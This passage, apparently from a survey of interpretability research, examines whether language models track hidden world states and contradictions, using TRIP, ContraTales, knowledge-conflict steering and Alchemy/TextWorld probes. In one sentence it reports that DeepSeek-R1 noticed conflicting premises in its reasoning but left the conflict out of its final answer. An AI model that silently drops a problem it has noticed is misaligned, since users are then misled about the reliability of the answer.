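Interchangeable names are an example of what neuro-symbolic AI researchers call reasoning shortcuts. We can count these shortcuts in a simplified version of the telephone story. Suppose one head predicts whether the telephone has power after an earlier sentence, and another predicts whether a later sentence requires the power to be on or off. A fixed rule outputs "conflict" when the two values differ. The only training labels are "conflict" and "no conflict".

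If both heads swap "on" and "off", the system still gets every conflict label right, even though it gets every telephone state wrong. In the story of the ringing telephone, the true values are "off" and "on" and the swapped values are "on" and "off", so both pairs conflict. When Ann leaves the telephone plugged in, the true values are "on" and "on" and the swapped values are "off" and "off", so neither pair conflicts.

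Each head can map the two true values to its own outputs in four ways (keep them, reverse them, always "on" or always "off"), which gives 16 combinations for two heads. Only two combinations fit the labels in all four possible situations, one where both heads keep the values and one where both reverse them. If the training data has no sentences that require the power to be off, two additional shortcuts fit, for a total of four combinations, because the data never tests what the second head does when the power is off.

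A single state label would remove the ambiguity in the complete case. If the system must label an unplugged telephone "off", the first head has to use the correct names, and the fixed rule then determines the names in the second head. One label is not enough for TRIP's system because it also learns its rule for comparing states. If one head reverses its names, the conflict detector can compensate, so a label for power in one head does not fix the names in any other. Each three-valued head would need correct labels for at least two of its values.

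A researcher could also fix the names after training by trying the six possible orders for each head on some labelled stories, then scoring the best one on other stories. A large improvement would show that the head had been tracking the state under another name.

### Scores that start at zero

Random guessing has a verifiability of 0.0%, averaged over ten runs of 322 pairs, so it succeeded at most once in 3,220 attempts. No system can score below zero, and a model can score zero either because it has learned nothing about the states or because it has learned a good deal but makes at least one mistake in every story.

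Small errors are enough to cause a near-random score. An object has 15 attributes, so at least 15 effect heads for the earlier sentence and 15 precondition heads for the later one can go wrong. If each of these 30 heads raised a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, the system would avoid all false alarms in only 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of cases. It would also need to predict at least one relevant state correctly, find the conflict and choose the right story.

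BERT and DeBERTa had a verifiability of zero even when trained with all four losses, including the state losses. Only nine of BERT's pairs and seven of DeBERTa's were consistent, so the score depended on the states in only those few pairs. Without the state losses, BERT found the right conflict in 56 pairs but got the states wrong in all of them. Without the story loss, about a third of BERT's consistent pairs were also verifiable. At that rate, about 18 of the 56 would have been verifiable. The zero out of 56 is evidence that the named predictions were wrong, but the interchangeable names are enough to explain it.

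Consistency also hides partial success, because it requires both the pair of sentences and the choice of story to be right, whereas macro-F1 gives credit for each correct decision. In the run without the story loss, RoBERTa had the highest macro-F1 for conflict detection (69.6%) but the lowest consistency (22.4%).

A five-sentence story has ten possible pairs of sentences, of which 1.2 conflict on average. A system that guessed the story and then named one pair at random would score about 6% on consistency, so the published random baseline of 11.3% must come from a more favourable way of guessing. RoBERTa's 6.8% with all four losses is below the published baseline but slightly above 6%. Always naming the most common pair of positions might be a better baseline than either, since it would show how well a system could score without reading the story.

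### States that the conflict detector does not need

The best system, RoBERTa without the story loss, clearly had some information about the states that did not affect its prediction of the conflict. It missed the conflict in more than 70% of the pairs where it predicted the right states for the conflicting sentences.

When the researchers removed the state scores from the detector's input, the macro-F1 for conflicts on the validation set barely changed. It rose from 65.1% to 66.7% for BERT and from 68.2% to 68.6% for DeBERTa, and fell from 70.9% to 70.3% for RoBERTa. The detector evidently did not need the named states, but the original detector may still have used them. The scores of the state heads also changed, which suggests that the researchers retrained the systems, and a retrained detector can learn to get the same information from the vectors.

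In the opposite test, the conflict detector received only the state scores. DeBERTa's state heads reached a macro-F1 of 81.0% for preconditions and 79.0% for effects, better than when the detector also received the vectors, yet the macro-F1 for conflicts was 53.0%. The system's states were mostly correct, but it could not use them to detect conflicts. Part of the reason may be that TRIP's states do not capture every conflict, though many conflicts are as explicit as the one in the telephone story.

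A more direct test would change the states without retraining. A researcher could overwrite the trained system's "no power" scores after sentence 2 with scores for "power" and see whether the conflict outputs for sentences 2 and 5 fall. If they stay the same, the detector is not using those scores. Replacing all the predicted states with the human labels would show how many missed conflicts come from errors in the state heads.

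All of this concerns systems with labels for the states. For systems without them, the best evidence of any useful information is BERT's consistency of 17.4%, about six points above the random baseline. Its vectors must have contained something relevant, which may have been the physical state itself or only a looser association between words such as "unplugged" and "ring".

### A probe before and after fine-tuning

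Testing whether a model learns intermediate states from training on the end task requires a model that has learned the end task. The plain RoBERTa, with 97% accuracy, is the obvious candidate. A researcher would compare the same probe on the pretrained model, the model fine-tuned on story labels, and a randomly initialised version. TRIP has about 18,800 state labels for its training stories, 8,700 for validation and 9,100 for testing, so the researcher could train probes on one set of stories and score them on another.

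The results could follow several patterns:

| Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Random | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Pretraining supplied the state and fine-tuning kept it |
| Low | High | Low | Training on the end task taught the state |
| High | Low | Low | Fine-tuning discarded the state or changed its form |
| High | High | High | The wording gives the state away |
| Low | Low | Low | The state is absent, or the probe cannot read it |

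Which vector a probe should read depends on the model. The pretrained transformer in the tiered system reads one sentence at a time, so a probe for the conflict would have to read the hidden representations of the conflict detector. A plain RoBERTa reads the whole story at once, so a probe could test whether the loss of power can still be decoded from its hidden representations at the point where the telephone rings.

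The researcher can keep some verbs out of the probe's training stories to guard against it merely learning to translate "unplugged" into "no power". If a probe trained only on unplugged telephones also classifies a telephone with a cut cord as having no power, it must be relying on a similarity that the model already represents.

A control task measures how much of a probe's score could come from the probe itself rather than the model. Here, each verb could get a random label that stays the same in every story, such as "red" for "unplugged" and "blue" for "dusted". Suppose a large probe scores 88% on power and 84% on the random labels, while a small one scores 82% and 58%. The small probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 24 points, compared with four for the large probe, so its result is much better evidence about the model despite the lower score on power.

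Even a selective probe may find information that the end task does not require, a risk described in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. One way to check this on TRIP would be to fine-tune a second RoBERTa on pairs in which power never decides the answer, such as pairs whose conflicts all involve wetness or location. If a probe reads power equally well from both models, its success is not evidence that choosing between the stories required power. If it succeeds only on the first model, the end task is probably the reason.

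Finally, the researcher would intervene by moving the model's internal vector along the direction that the probe associates with power, then measure the effect on the choice of story. Any large change to a vector can disrupt a model, so the control is to move the vector equally far in a random direction, or in the direction found for the "red" and "blue" labels. This should have much less effect. The effect of the intervention should also be specific. If it restores power to the telephone, the model should stop rejecting the story in which the telephone rings, but still reject the one in which a towel is wet without having been near water.

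### What a probe result proves

A randomly initialised model is used as a baseline because it has learned nothing, so whatever a probe finds in it must come from the input, the architecture or the probe itself. Zhong and Andreas tested how much these can contribute. In one version of their experiment, they trained only the output layer of a random transformer, which is much like training a linear probe on it. Accuracy was 0.4% on modular addition, 17.7% on looking up a value, 27.3% on decimal addition and 92.3% on balancing parentheses, which was also the median accuracy of fully trained transformers of the same size on that task.

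A probe score of 92% could therefore be strong evidence that a model encodes one property but no evidence that it encodes another. Each state needs its own measured baseline, because the baselines for power, wetness and location may differ as much as those for addition and parentheses do.

When the two researchers trained both the input embeddings and the output layer, leaving everything in between random, the models reached 100% accuracy on all four tasks. They attribute this to "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings steer the hidden representations into a small part of the available space where the random layers already perform the right computation. The models also contained structures that look like learned mechanisms. Their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained models, and the embeddings for modular addition formed circles.

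A random transformer used as a baseline has learned nothing, but it may already be capable of useful computation on suitable inputs. If a probe scores well on it, we can't use that probe to determine whether training created the intermediate state, but a trained model may still have the state.

The same concern applies to interventions. If a researcher uses optimisation to search for a direction that changes the answer in the desired way, the search may find a route through the network that the model never uses on ordinary stories. An effect on the answer therefore proves only that the route exists. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the direction on one set of stories and testing it on others, and by running the same search on a random model. Zhong and Andreas similarly conclude that there may be a basic limit to what studying parameters directly can reveal without looking at how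 the model behaves on natural data.

Their memorisation experiment suggests that the problem is less serious for facts about the world. They trained transformers to recall arbitrary values for pairs of numbers. Fully trained models recalled 80.5% of the values, but models with random middle layers recalled only 4.5%. The fact that a telephone needs power to ring is more like an arbitrary value than a rule of arithmetic, so a random transformer is unlikely to contain it. If a probe could detect that a telephone was dead, even when the text used unfamiliar verbs, in a trained RoBERTa but not in a random one, it would be hard to attribute the result to the architecture alone. An intervention would still be needed to show that the model uses the fact.

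A probe's failure to find a state is stronger evidence that the model didn't learn it if the same probe, trained on the same number of stories, finds another state of comparable difficulty. It is weak evidence if there were only a few examples, as is the case for TRIP's rarer attributes.

### Whether anyone has tried this on TRIP

No one seems to have published a probe of a frozen model on TRIP. Storks and colleagues did not include one in the original study. The table of contents of Storks's 2024 dissertation lists an analysis of attention in language models prompted with TRIP stories, but no such probe. Attention patterns show which words a model draws on, but they don't show whether a state such as power can be read from its vectors.

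*Coherence Measurement and Verifiable Natural Language Understanding*, a web page from SLED, the University of Michigan lab behind TRIP, lists nine unpublished student projects from autumn 2021. Judging by their titles, most aimed to improve the scores with other pretrained models, more data or different network designs. An unpublished probe may exist elsewhere, but the data and code have been public since 2021.

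Khalifa and Tavernor suspected that BERT's vectors already held enough information about the physical states and that the heads were failing to extract it. Their memory networks were meant to be better heads, but they trained these together with the rest of the system instead of on a frozen model. The training failed, so the experiment could not confirm or refute their suspicion. They also considered giving BERT the whole story at once, which would have allowed its vectors for the ring to include information about the earlier unplugging, but did not pursue it.

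## Whether language models register contradictions they were not trained to report

Training on TRIP's story labels did not produce a working conflict detector, but an ordinary language model might represent contradictions anyway. After reading "Ann unplugged the telephone", a model will predict the rest of the story better if it assigns a lower probability to the telephone ringing. Pretraining could therefore produce an internal signal of contradiction without any contradiction labels.

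Researchers have looked for such a signal in three situations:

- Two sentences of the same text contradict each other, as in TRIP.
- A text contradicts something the model learned in pretraining, such as a passage that names the wrong capital of France. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.
- A single sentence describes something physically impossible, such as chilling a drink with fire.

Success in one situation does not guarantee success in another. The ringing telephone, for example, contradicts an earlier sentence but no general knowledge.

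### Classifiers tested on parts of a text

Researchers can check whether a classifier relies on the right sentences by removing them and seeing whether its answer changes. Storks and Chai (2021), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, did this with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which they had fine-tuned only on end tasks. One task, conversational entailment, is to decide whether a statement follows from a conversation. In one example, speaker A says she has a cast on her leg because she went back to an aerobics class, B says "Oh, no", and A adds that she ripped the ligaments in her ankle. The classifier must decide whether it follows that A ripped them at aerobics class.

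A conversation with *N* turns contains *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 spans of consecutive turns, counting single turns and the whole conversation. The aerobics example has six, and only the whole conversation supports the statement. A classifier that uses the right evidence should therefore answer "yes" to the whole and "no" to the other five spans. For each test statement that follows from its conversation, two annotators marked the turns that support it, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.91. Their marks determine the right answer for every span.

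Strict consistency is the share of test examples in which the classifier gets the full conversation and every span right. Lenient consistency gives partial credit for spans. The 2021 paper calls these scores coherence, and Storks renamed them in the dissertation. The results on the 178 test examples, in percent, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Strict consistency | Lenient consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
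| Always the more common answer | 57.8 | – | – |
| BERT | 55.8 | 28.5 | 35.7 |
| RoBERTa | 70.9 | 39.0 | 47.5 |
| RoBERTa, first trained on MultiNLI | 78.5 | 50.6 | 58.2 |
| DeBERTa | 67.4 | 37.2 | 45.2 |

MultiNLI is a large dataset for a similar task. Strict consistency was 27 to 32 points below accuracy for every model. The researchers concluded that incoherent intermediate predictions support much of the models' performance.

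The table gives no baseline for consistency, but its first row implies one. If the more common answer is right 57.8% of the time, the statements that do not follow make up either 57.8% or 42.2% of the test set. A classifier that always answered "no" would get all of those examples and their spans right. Its strict consistency would be at least 42.2%, higher than that of any model except the RoBERTa with extra training. The low scores do show that the classifiers answer erratically on fragments, but they are a poor measure of how much evidence the classifiers use when they have the whole conversation.

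The other task was ART, the story dataset on which RoBERTa's score fell from 87.8% to 55.0%. DeBERTa fell from 88.4% to 59.8% and BERT from 66.7% to 42.3%. The researchers set each model's threshold for a confident choice to maximize consistency, so these scores are, if anything, too high.

All of this evidence concerns outputs, not hidden representations.

### Contradictions within a text

The closest match to TRIP's conflicts is ContraTales, a set of 2,000 machine-written stories. The first sentence of each story sets a constraint, such as that Jack has been bald for ten years. Several sentences later, the ending either fits the constraint or breaks it, for example by sending Jack for a haircut. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) ran frozen models over these stories and trained a linear probe on the hidden vector at the last full stop to predict whether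 the ending contradicted the story. The models were mainly from Google's Gemma-2 family, and nobody had fine-tuned them to report contradictions.

The probe reached an F1 of 0.84 on the 27-billion-parameter version, and 0.70 in one analysis and 0.75 in another on the 9-billion version. The signal generally appeared by layers 8 to 12 and then levelled off. For comparison, a classifier that measured how many of the ending's word sequences were new to the story scored 0.66, one that counted new names scored 0.55, and one based on attention patterns scored 0.48.

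These baselines are weaker than they look. If half the endings are contradictory, a classifier that calls every ending contradictory has an F1 of 0.67. The larger model beats that by a substantial margin and the smaller model by a modest one. A language model wrote the endings and may have phrased the contradictory ones differently, but none of the baselines classifies the ending's wording alone. A probe given only the last sentence would show how much of the score comes from phrasing.

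The researchers also trained the models for two more passes on 1,000 consistent endings, without contradiction labels, and then trained new probes. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 for the 9-billion-parameter model, and by 0.10 and 0.17 for two smaller models. Training on text alone may therefore have sharpened the distinction between consistent and contradictory endings. But if the 2,000 endings were split evenly between the two kinds, the models had trained on every consistent one, and the new probes may partly have separated familiar endings from unfamiliar ones.

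O'Neill and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to a model's hidden vectors while it writes. They used the direction of a probe trained to separate unsupported text from faithful text, and added it at layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model as it summarised news articles. Adding a large positive multiple led to unsupported claims in 86% of summaries, according to a judge model. A large negative multiple lowered that rate to 35%, but the rate of repetitive summaries rose to 84%.

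The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but it may have more to do with repetition than with contradiction, since a summary that repeats itself has less room for invented claims. When the researchers ran a probe of this kind on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive. They did not steer the model on ContraTales, so for contradictions within a story, their evidence shows that a probe can decode the contradiction but not that the model uses it.

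*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested shorter and more abstract contradictions on a later model, Gemma 3 4B. The 85 prompts came from 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had one coherent counterpart, such as a square drawn inside a circle. The probe read the last position of the prompt, just before the model answered, to separate coherent statements from the rest.

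The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. A baseline that used only prompt length scored 0.54, and baselines that used the prompt's words or letter sequences scored at most 0.52. All versions of a case were kept together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by relying on a paraphrase it was trained on. Results this good were rare when Lee shuffled the labels within each case (corrected *p* = 0.018).

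The model's own answers were less discriminating. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones, and its balanced accuracy at separating coherent from incoherent was 0.67. Lee also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. One feature responded only to paradoxes, and to just 9% of them, or about three prompts. The study shows decodability in a small sample, but it included no intervention, and because every coherent statement was written as a control, the probe may have detected something else that the controls share.

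Even a model that represents a contradiction may not mention it. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which tests models on long chains of premises, five instruction-tuned models scored 0.000 at flagging a contradictory premise. They usually followed the chain and answered "True". As with TRIP's named heads, a score of zero does not prove that the information was absent. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a case in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified two conflicting conditions in its written reasoning, then chose one, calculated an answer and left the conflict out of its final response.

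### Conflicts with what a model learned in pretraining

Researchers create a knowledge conflict by asking a model a question without supporting text, recording its answer, and then supplying a passage that supports a different answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama3-8B and the NQSwap question set in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. The residual stream is the hidden vector to which each layer adds its results. They applied a linear probe to this vector at the end of the prompt to predict whether the passage agreed with the model's memorised answer or contradicted it.

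The probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. The early layers are a weak control. If every prompt ends with the same words, the vectors at that position start out almost identical, and a probe must fail until attention has brought in information from the passage. The rise above chance shows when that information arrives, but not whether it concerns a conflict. A passage altered to contradict a well-known fact may also read oddly, and the probe could be detecting that instead.

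A second probe, trained only on conflicting prompts, predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. Its accuracy rose up to layer 16, slightly later than the first probe's. The researchers suggested that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict. The order fits that account, but they did not change either signal, so the choice may not depend on the detection.

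A follow-up study did change the model's choice. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed between answers from the passage and answers from memory. To make the model answer from memory, they subtracted the features associated with the passage and added those associated with memory:

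h′ = h + α(−g(z⁻) + g(z⁺)).

Here z⁻ and z⁺ are the amounts of each feature to remove and add, *g* converts features back into a hidden vector, and α sets the strength of the edit. In Llama3-8B, the researchers edited layers 13 to 16. Without editing, the model gave its memorised answer to 26.6% of the conflicting NQSwap questions. An older steering method raised this to 37.9%, and the researchers report that their own method outperformed existing representation-editing methods by 10%. *REAL* (2025) later obtained gains on the same model with a wider set of layers that also included 5, 11 and 12.

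These interventions show that the model uses the edited features to choose a source, but not that it uses the conflict signal. Zhao and colleagues selected the features by comparing two groups of prompts that both contained a conflict, so any signal that a conflict was present would be similar in both groups.

A better test would steer along the direction that separates conflicting prompts from ordinary ones. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) did so for models that write computer code, where a prompt may contradict what a model has learned about a programming library. If μ_c and μ_r are the average hidden vectors for conflicting and regular prompts, and *w* is the conflict probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the steering vector is

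s = ((μ_c − μ_r)·w) w.

Adding or subtracting *s* could change which source the model used, though how well this worked depended on the task and on the source the researchers wanted it to use. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly takes the average difference between clean and conflicting prompts at the layer where they differ most in angle. It then adds a multiple of that difference at the final token to shift the model between using the passage and using its memory.

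Of the knowledge-conflict experiments, these two come closest to showing that a model uses the conflict signal. However, they measured which source the answer came from, and steering the model towards the passage could change the source without affecting whether the model treats the passage as contradictory. The roles of the components involved may also vary. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports earlier findings that attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) that favoured the passage could switch to favouring memory when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

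The relevant layers also depend on the type of conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models that had stored contradictory facts in their parameters. It used activation patching and related interventions, and located the conflict in the last few layers of all four models tested, whereas the probes on Llama3-8B had peaked near the middle.

### Impossible events

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that the probabilities language models assign to sentences do not reliably distinguish impossible events from merely unlikely ones. Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", presumably because brakes have more to do with cars.

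Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at hidden representations instead. They used sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people and language models distinguish four categories of events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the hidden vector at the full stop of one sentence from the vector at the full stop of the other, and averaged the differences. To classify a new pair of sentences, they compared how far each sentence's vector pointed in the direction of the average difference. They used cross-validation to choose the layer for each model and pair of categories.

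On three other datasets, these directions matched or outperformed sentence probability in models with at least two billion parameters, including Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2. They also outperformed random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. Smaller models gave mixed results. The directions still worked on pairs designed to mislead a model through word associations, such as research funded by a microscope or by a traveller, but sentence probability failed systematically on them.

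The directions also captured degrees of possibility. The researchers fitted a small classifier to Gemma-2-9B's positions along three of them and compared its estimates with people's judgements:

| Event | People who called it possible | Estimate from hidden vectors | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
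| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

In OLMo-2-7B, inconceivable sentences became separable first, and the distinction between improbable and impossible events developed last, both during pretraining and from layer to layer. Since the training text had no labels for possibility, this is good evidence that word prediction can produce an intermediate state that was not a training target.

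It is less certain whether the models use these directions. Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B as they completed 30 sentence openings. For "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma's usual completions included a spoon and a bottle of milk. When steered towards the impossible, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake". On average, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to the completions as the researchers steered from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

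The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Some steered completions were fragments such as "3" and "Japanese", and any strong disturbance can make text more surprising. They compared steering with no steering, but did not report results for steering in a random direction. The experiment shows that the directions can influence what a model writes, but it did not test whether the model relies on them when it judges someone else's sentence, which would be closer to what TRIP requires.

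### Pretrained models and TRIP's conflict detector

The probe on ContraTales was trained on labels for whether a story contradicts itself. TRIP's conflict detector, when trained without conflict labels, learned from similar labels for which of two stories contradicts itself. Neither kind of label shows where the contradiction is. The probe found a usable signal, but the detector could not even choose the right story.

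A likely reason is that the pretrained model had already processed the whole story, so the probe only had to find a direction in vectors that combined information from all of it. TRIP's detector received a separate vector for each sentence and had to learn from scratch how to relate them. The plain RoBERTa that reached 97% from the story labels fits this explanation, since it could use its pretrained attention across the full text.

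But the probe also had an easier task, because it only had to recognise that the ending contradicted something. In the telephone story, that amounts to flagging the sentence in which the phone rings. TRIP's consistency score also requires identifying the sentence in which the phone is unplugged.

None of these studies shows that a pretrained model keeps track of which earlier sentence a contradiction involves. O'Neill and colleagues estimated how much each part of Gemma-2-9B contributed to the probe's score at layer 10. For both news and stories, the feedforward networks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the one in layer 9 lowered it. The attention heads showed no stable pattern. Some of them must carry information from the first sentence to the last, but which heads do so may vary between stories. Activation patching could trace the route. A researcher would replace the vectors for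 "bald" with those from a story in which Jack has long hair, then check whether the contradiction score at the haircut falls.

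## World states in models fine-tuned on Alchemy and TextWorld

In 2021, Li and colleagues looked directly for unstated facts like the telephone's loss of power. They fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, BART and T5, to predict the next step in texts about a changing situation, without training them on labels for the situation itself. They then tested whether a probe could read the situation from the models' hidden representations.

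BART and T5 each have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output using the encoder's vectors. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so its vector for a word can reflect later sentences. All the probes in the study were applied to the encoder's vectors.

### Beakers and text games

Alchemy is a dataset about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text starts with a list of the beakers' contents, always in the same form, followed by human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. In an example from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023), the first beaker has one unit of green, the second has two of red, and the third has three of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into beaker 1 and then mix. Afterwards the first beaker has four units of brown and the third is empty, although the instructions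 don't mention brown or an empty beaker.

BART and T5 learned to predict the next instruction from the opening list of beaker contents and the instructions so far. The training set had 3,657 sequences and the test set had 245. The text gives the full starting state and every instruction has a definite result, so a program can calculate the contents of every beaker after each step.

TextWorld is software that generates simple text adventure games. A transcript describes a room and the objects in it, then alternates between the player's actions and the game's responses. The models learned to predict both. Li and colleagues used 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine worlds for testing. A game's state consists of properties, such as whether a chest is open, and relations, such as whether a key is in the chest.

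A player who has not explored every room cannot know all of these facts, so each one is true, false or unknown. The researchers decided which facts were unknown by training a separate BART model on transcripts and using its confidence, so some of the TextWorld labels depend on that model's predictions.

### The proposition probe

The probe tests propositions such as "the second beaker has 2 red". It has three parts:

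- The **embedder** writes the proposition as an English sentence, runs it through the same encoder, and averages the resulting vectors.
- The **localizer** selects the vectors in the text where the probe should look. In Alchemy these are the vectors for the beaker's entry in the opening list, and in TextWorld they are the vectors for every mention of the object. The localizer averages them too.
- The **classifier** is linear. In Alchemy, it transforms the localizer's vector and chooses the proposition whose embedding matches it best.

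For beaker *b*, the predicted volume *v* and colour *c* are those that maximise

embed(*v*, *c*, *b*) · (*W* loc(*b*) + *u*),

where *W* and *u* are the only parameters the probe learns. The TextWorld version is similar but produces three scores, for true, false and unknown.

The words in the opening list never change, so a probe that used only those words would always give the original contents. A probe can be right about a drained beaker only if the encoder has carried information from the later instruction back to that beaker's entry. Among probes of single words, those on the colour word in the beaker's own entry were the most accurate. Probes of other beakers' entries did barely better than guessing the most common contents.

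The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the embedder. When the researchers described each proposition to the BART probe with a numerical code instead of an English sentence, the share of beakers it got right fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, which is worse than assuming that nothing ever changes. If they had used only this version of the probe, they might have concluded that BART had no information about the beakers.

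### Results and baselines

Li and colleagues report two scores, which the table gives as percentages. Entity exact match is the share of entities for which the probe gets every proposition right. The entities are beakers in Alchemy, and objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld. State exact match is the share of texts for which the probe gets every entity right. For the models without pretraining, the table shows the best result from several network sizes.

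| Model or baseline | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, pretrained only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
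| Randomly initialised | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Always predict no change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always predict the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The random network scores 64.9% on Alchemy, only 10.6 points below T5, so the entity score is easy to do well on. The random network's vectors preserve enough of the opening list for a probe to read the beakers' original contents, and most beakers still have those contents.

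Whole states are a better test because every text contains at least one instruction, so predicting no change scores zero. T5's 14.3% is far above the random network's 0.4%, but the probe still got at least one beaker wrong in six out of seven texts. The 14.3% is close to the 14.0% (0.755⁷) that the entity score of 75.5% would give if errors on the seven beakers were independent.

The TextWorld entity scores have a high baseline. Kim and Schuster point out that some facts hold in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. They found that always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%, compared with T5's 96.9%.

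Li and colleagues also trained probes to read one object's state from the vectors of another object chosen at random. On the texts where this was possible, T5's entity score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Much of the information the probe needed was evidently not specific to the object, and may have been general knowledge of how these games are set up.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning contributed

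Fine-tuning T5 to predict the next instruction barely improved the probe's score for the contents of the beakers. On Alchemy entities, the score rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. A network fine-tuned without pretraining scored 62.8%, level with assuming no change and slightly below the random network. The researchers concluded that pretraining was responsible for most of the state information.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect on the whole-state scores. On Alchemy, it raised them from 4.3% to 14.3% for T5 and from 1.1% to 7.6% for BART. On TextWorld, it more than doubled BART's score. BART scored only 1.5% on Alchemy when it was fine-tuned without pretraining, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning achieved much alone. Pretraining seems to have given the models a general ability to connect an instruction with the object it affects, while fine-tuning seems to have made the result more complete or easier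 for a linear probe to read.

The network without pretraining failed, but this is weak evidence about text prediction in general, because it had only a few thousand short sequences from which to learn English, colours and counting. T5's pretraining was also text prediction, on far more text, so T5 learned whatever it represented about the beakers without intermediate supervision.

### Emptying two beakers at once

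To test whether the models used this information, Li and colleagues edited the encoder's vectors and let the decoder write the next instruction. For this experiment they fine-tuned the models on machine-written Alchemy texts, so that a program could check the output. The procedure was as follows:

1. Encode a text in which an instruction drains all the liquid from beaker 1. Call the vectors C₁.
2. Encode a text with the same opening list in which an instruction drains beaker 2 instead. Call these vectors C₂.
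3. In C₁, replace the vectors for beaker 2's entry in the opening list with those from C₂. Call the result C_mix.
4. Have the decoder write an instruction from C_mix.

The replaced vectors belong to the same words in both texts, so they differ only in what the encoder added from the rest of the text. No sentence in either text says that both beakers are empty. If the vectors carry the state and the decoder uses it, the decoder should now avoid draining, pouring or mixing either beaker.

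With C_mix, 75.4% of T5's instructions were compatible with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% with C₁ and 29.1% with C₂. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The edit also left most of the original information in place. With C_mix, 86.8% of T5's instructions were compatible with beaker 1 being empty, compared with 93.0% with C₁.

This is direct evidence that the models used something in those vectors. Kim and Schuster object that the models may have used very little, because the instruction behind C₂ always drained the beaker completely. The word "drain" could have left a simple mark on the beaker's entry, with no record of volumes or colours. They suggest repeating the experiment with operations that do not reveal the final state. For example, a researcher could transplant the entry for a beaker that had just received two units of green, then check whether the decoder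 treated it as holding the right amount. Still, emptiness is an intermediate state, and the experiment is good evidence that the models used it.

### How many of the beakers required tracking

Kim and Schuster also reanalysed the probe's results on Alchemy. Of the beakers probed, 62.7% still had their original contents and another 24.9% had become empty. Kim and Schuster classed both groups as trivial, since a probe can copy the opening list for the unchanged beakers and react to an emptying instruction for the empty ones. The probe correctly identified the contents of 86.8% of these beakers. The remaining 12.4% of beakers had changed to other contents, such as the four units of brown, and the probe was right for only 3.1% of them.

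In the original study's error analysis, BART's probe was wrong about 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. In almost two thirds of its errors, it predicted that the beaker was empty. Its error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

"Trivial" is a little harsh for the emptied beakers, because an instruction may refer to "the orange beaker", and the model then has to work out which beaker is orange before it can mark the right entry. But the 3.1% is hardly any evidence that a linear probe can recover a new volume or colour. The model could be failing to track the state, or failing at the arithmetic and colour mixing that Alchemy also requires.

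The low accuracy could also be due to the linear probe. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the state from the frozen encoder's vectors, it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder on a randomly initialised encoder got none right. The encoder's vectors contained enough information to work out the state in about half of the texts, although a probe as large as a decoder may have inferred some of the state itself.

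### Why the next sentence says more than a plausibility label

Predicting the next instruction gives a model more information about the state than TRIP's story labels do. Suppose that one of the seven beakers is empty and that the writer picks one of the other six at random for the next instruction. A model that doesn't use the state gives each beaker a probability of 1/7 and has a loss of log 7, or 1.95. Tracking which beakers are empty lets the model exclude them, which lowers the loss to log 6, or 1.79, when one is empty and to log 4, or 1.39, when three are.

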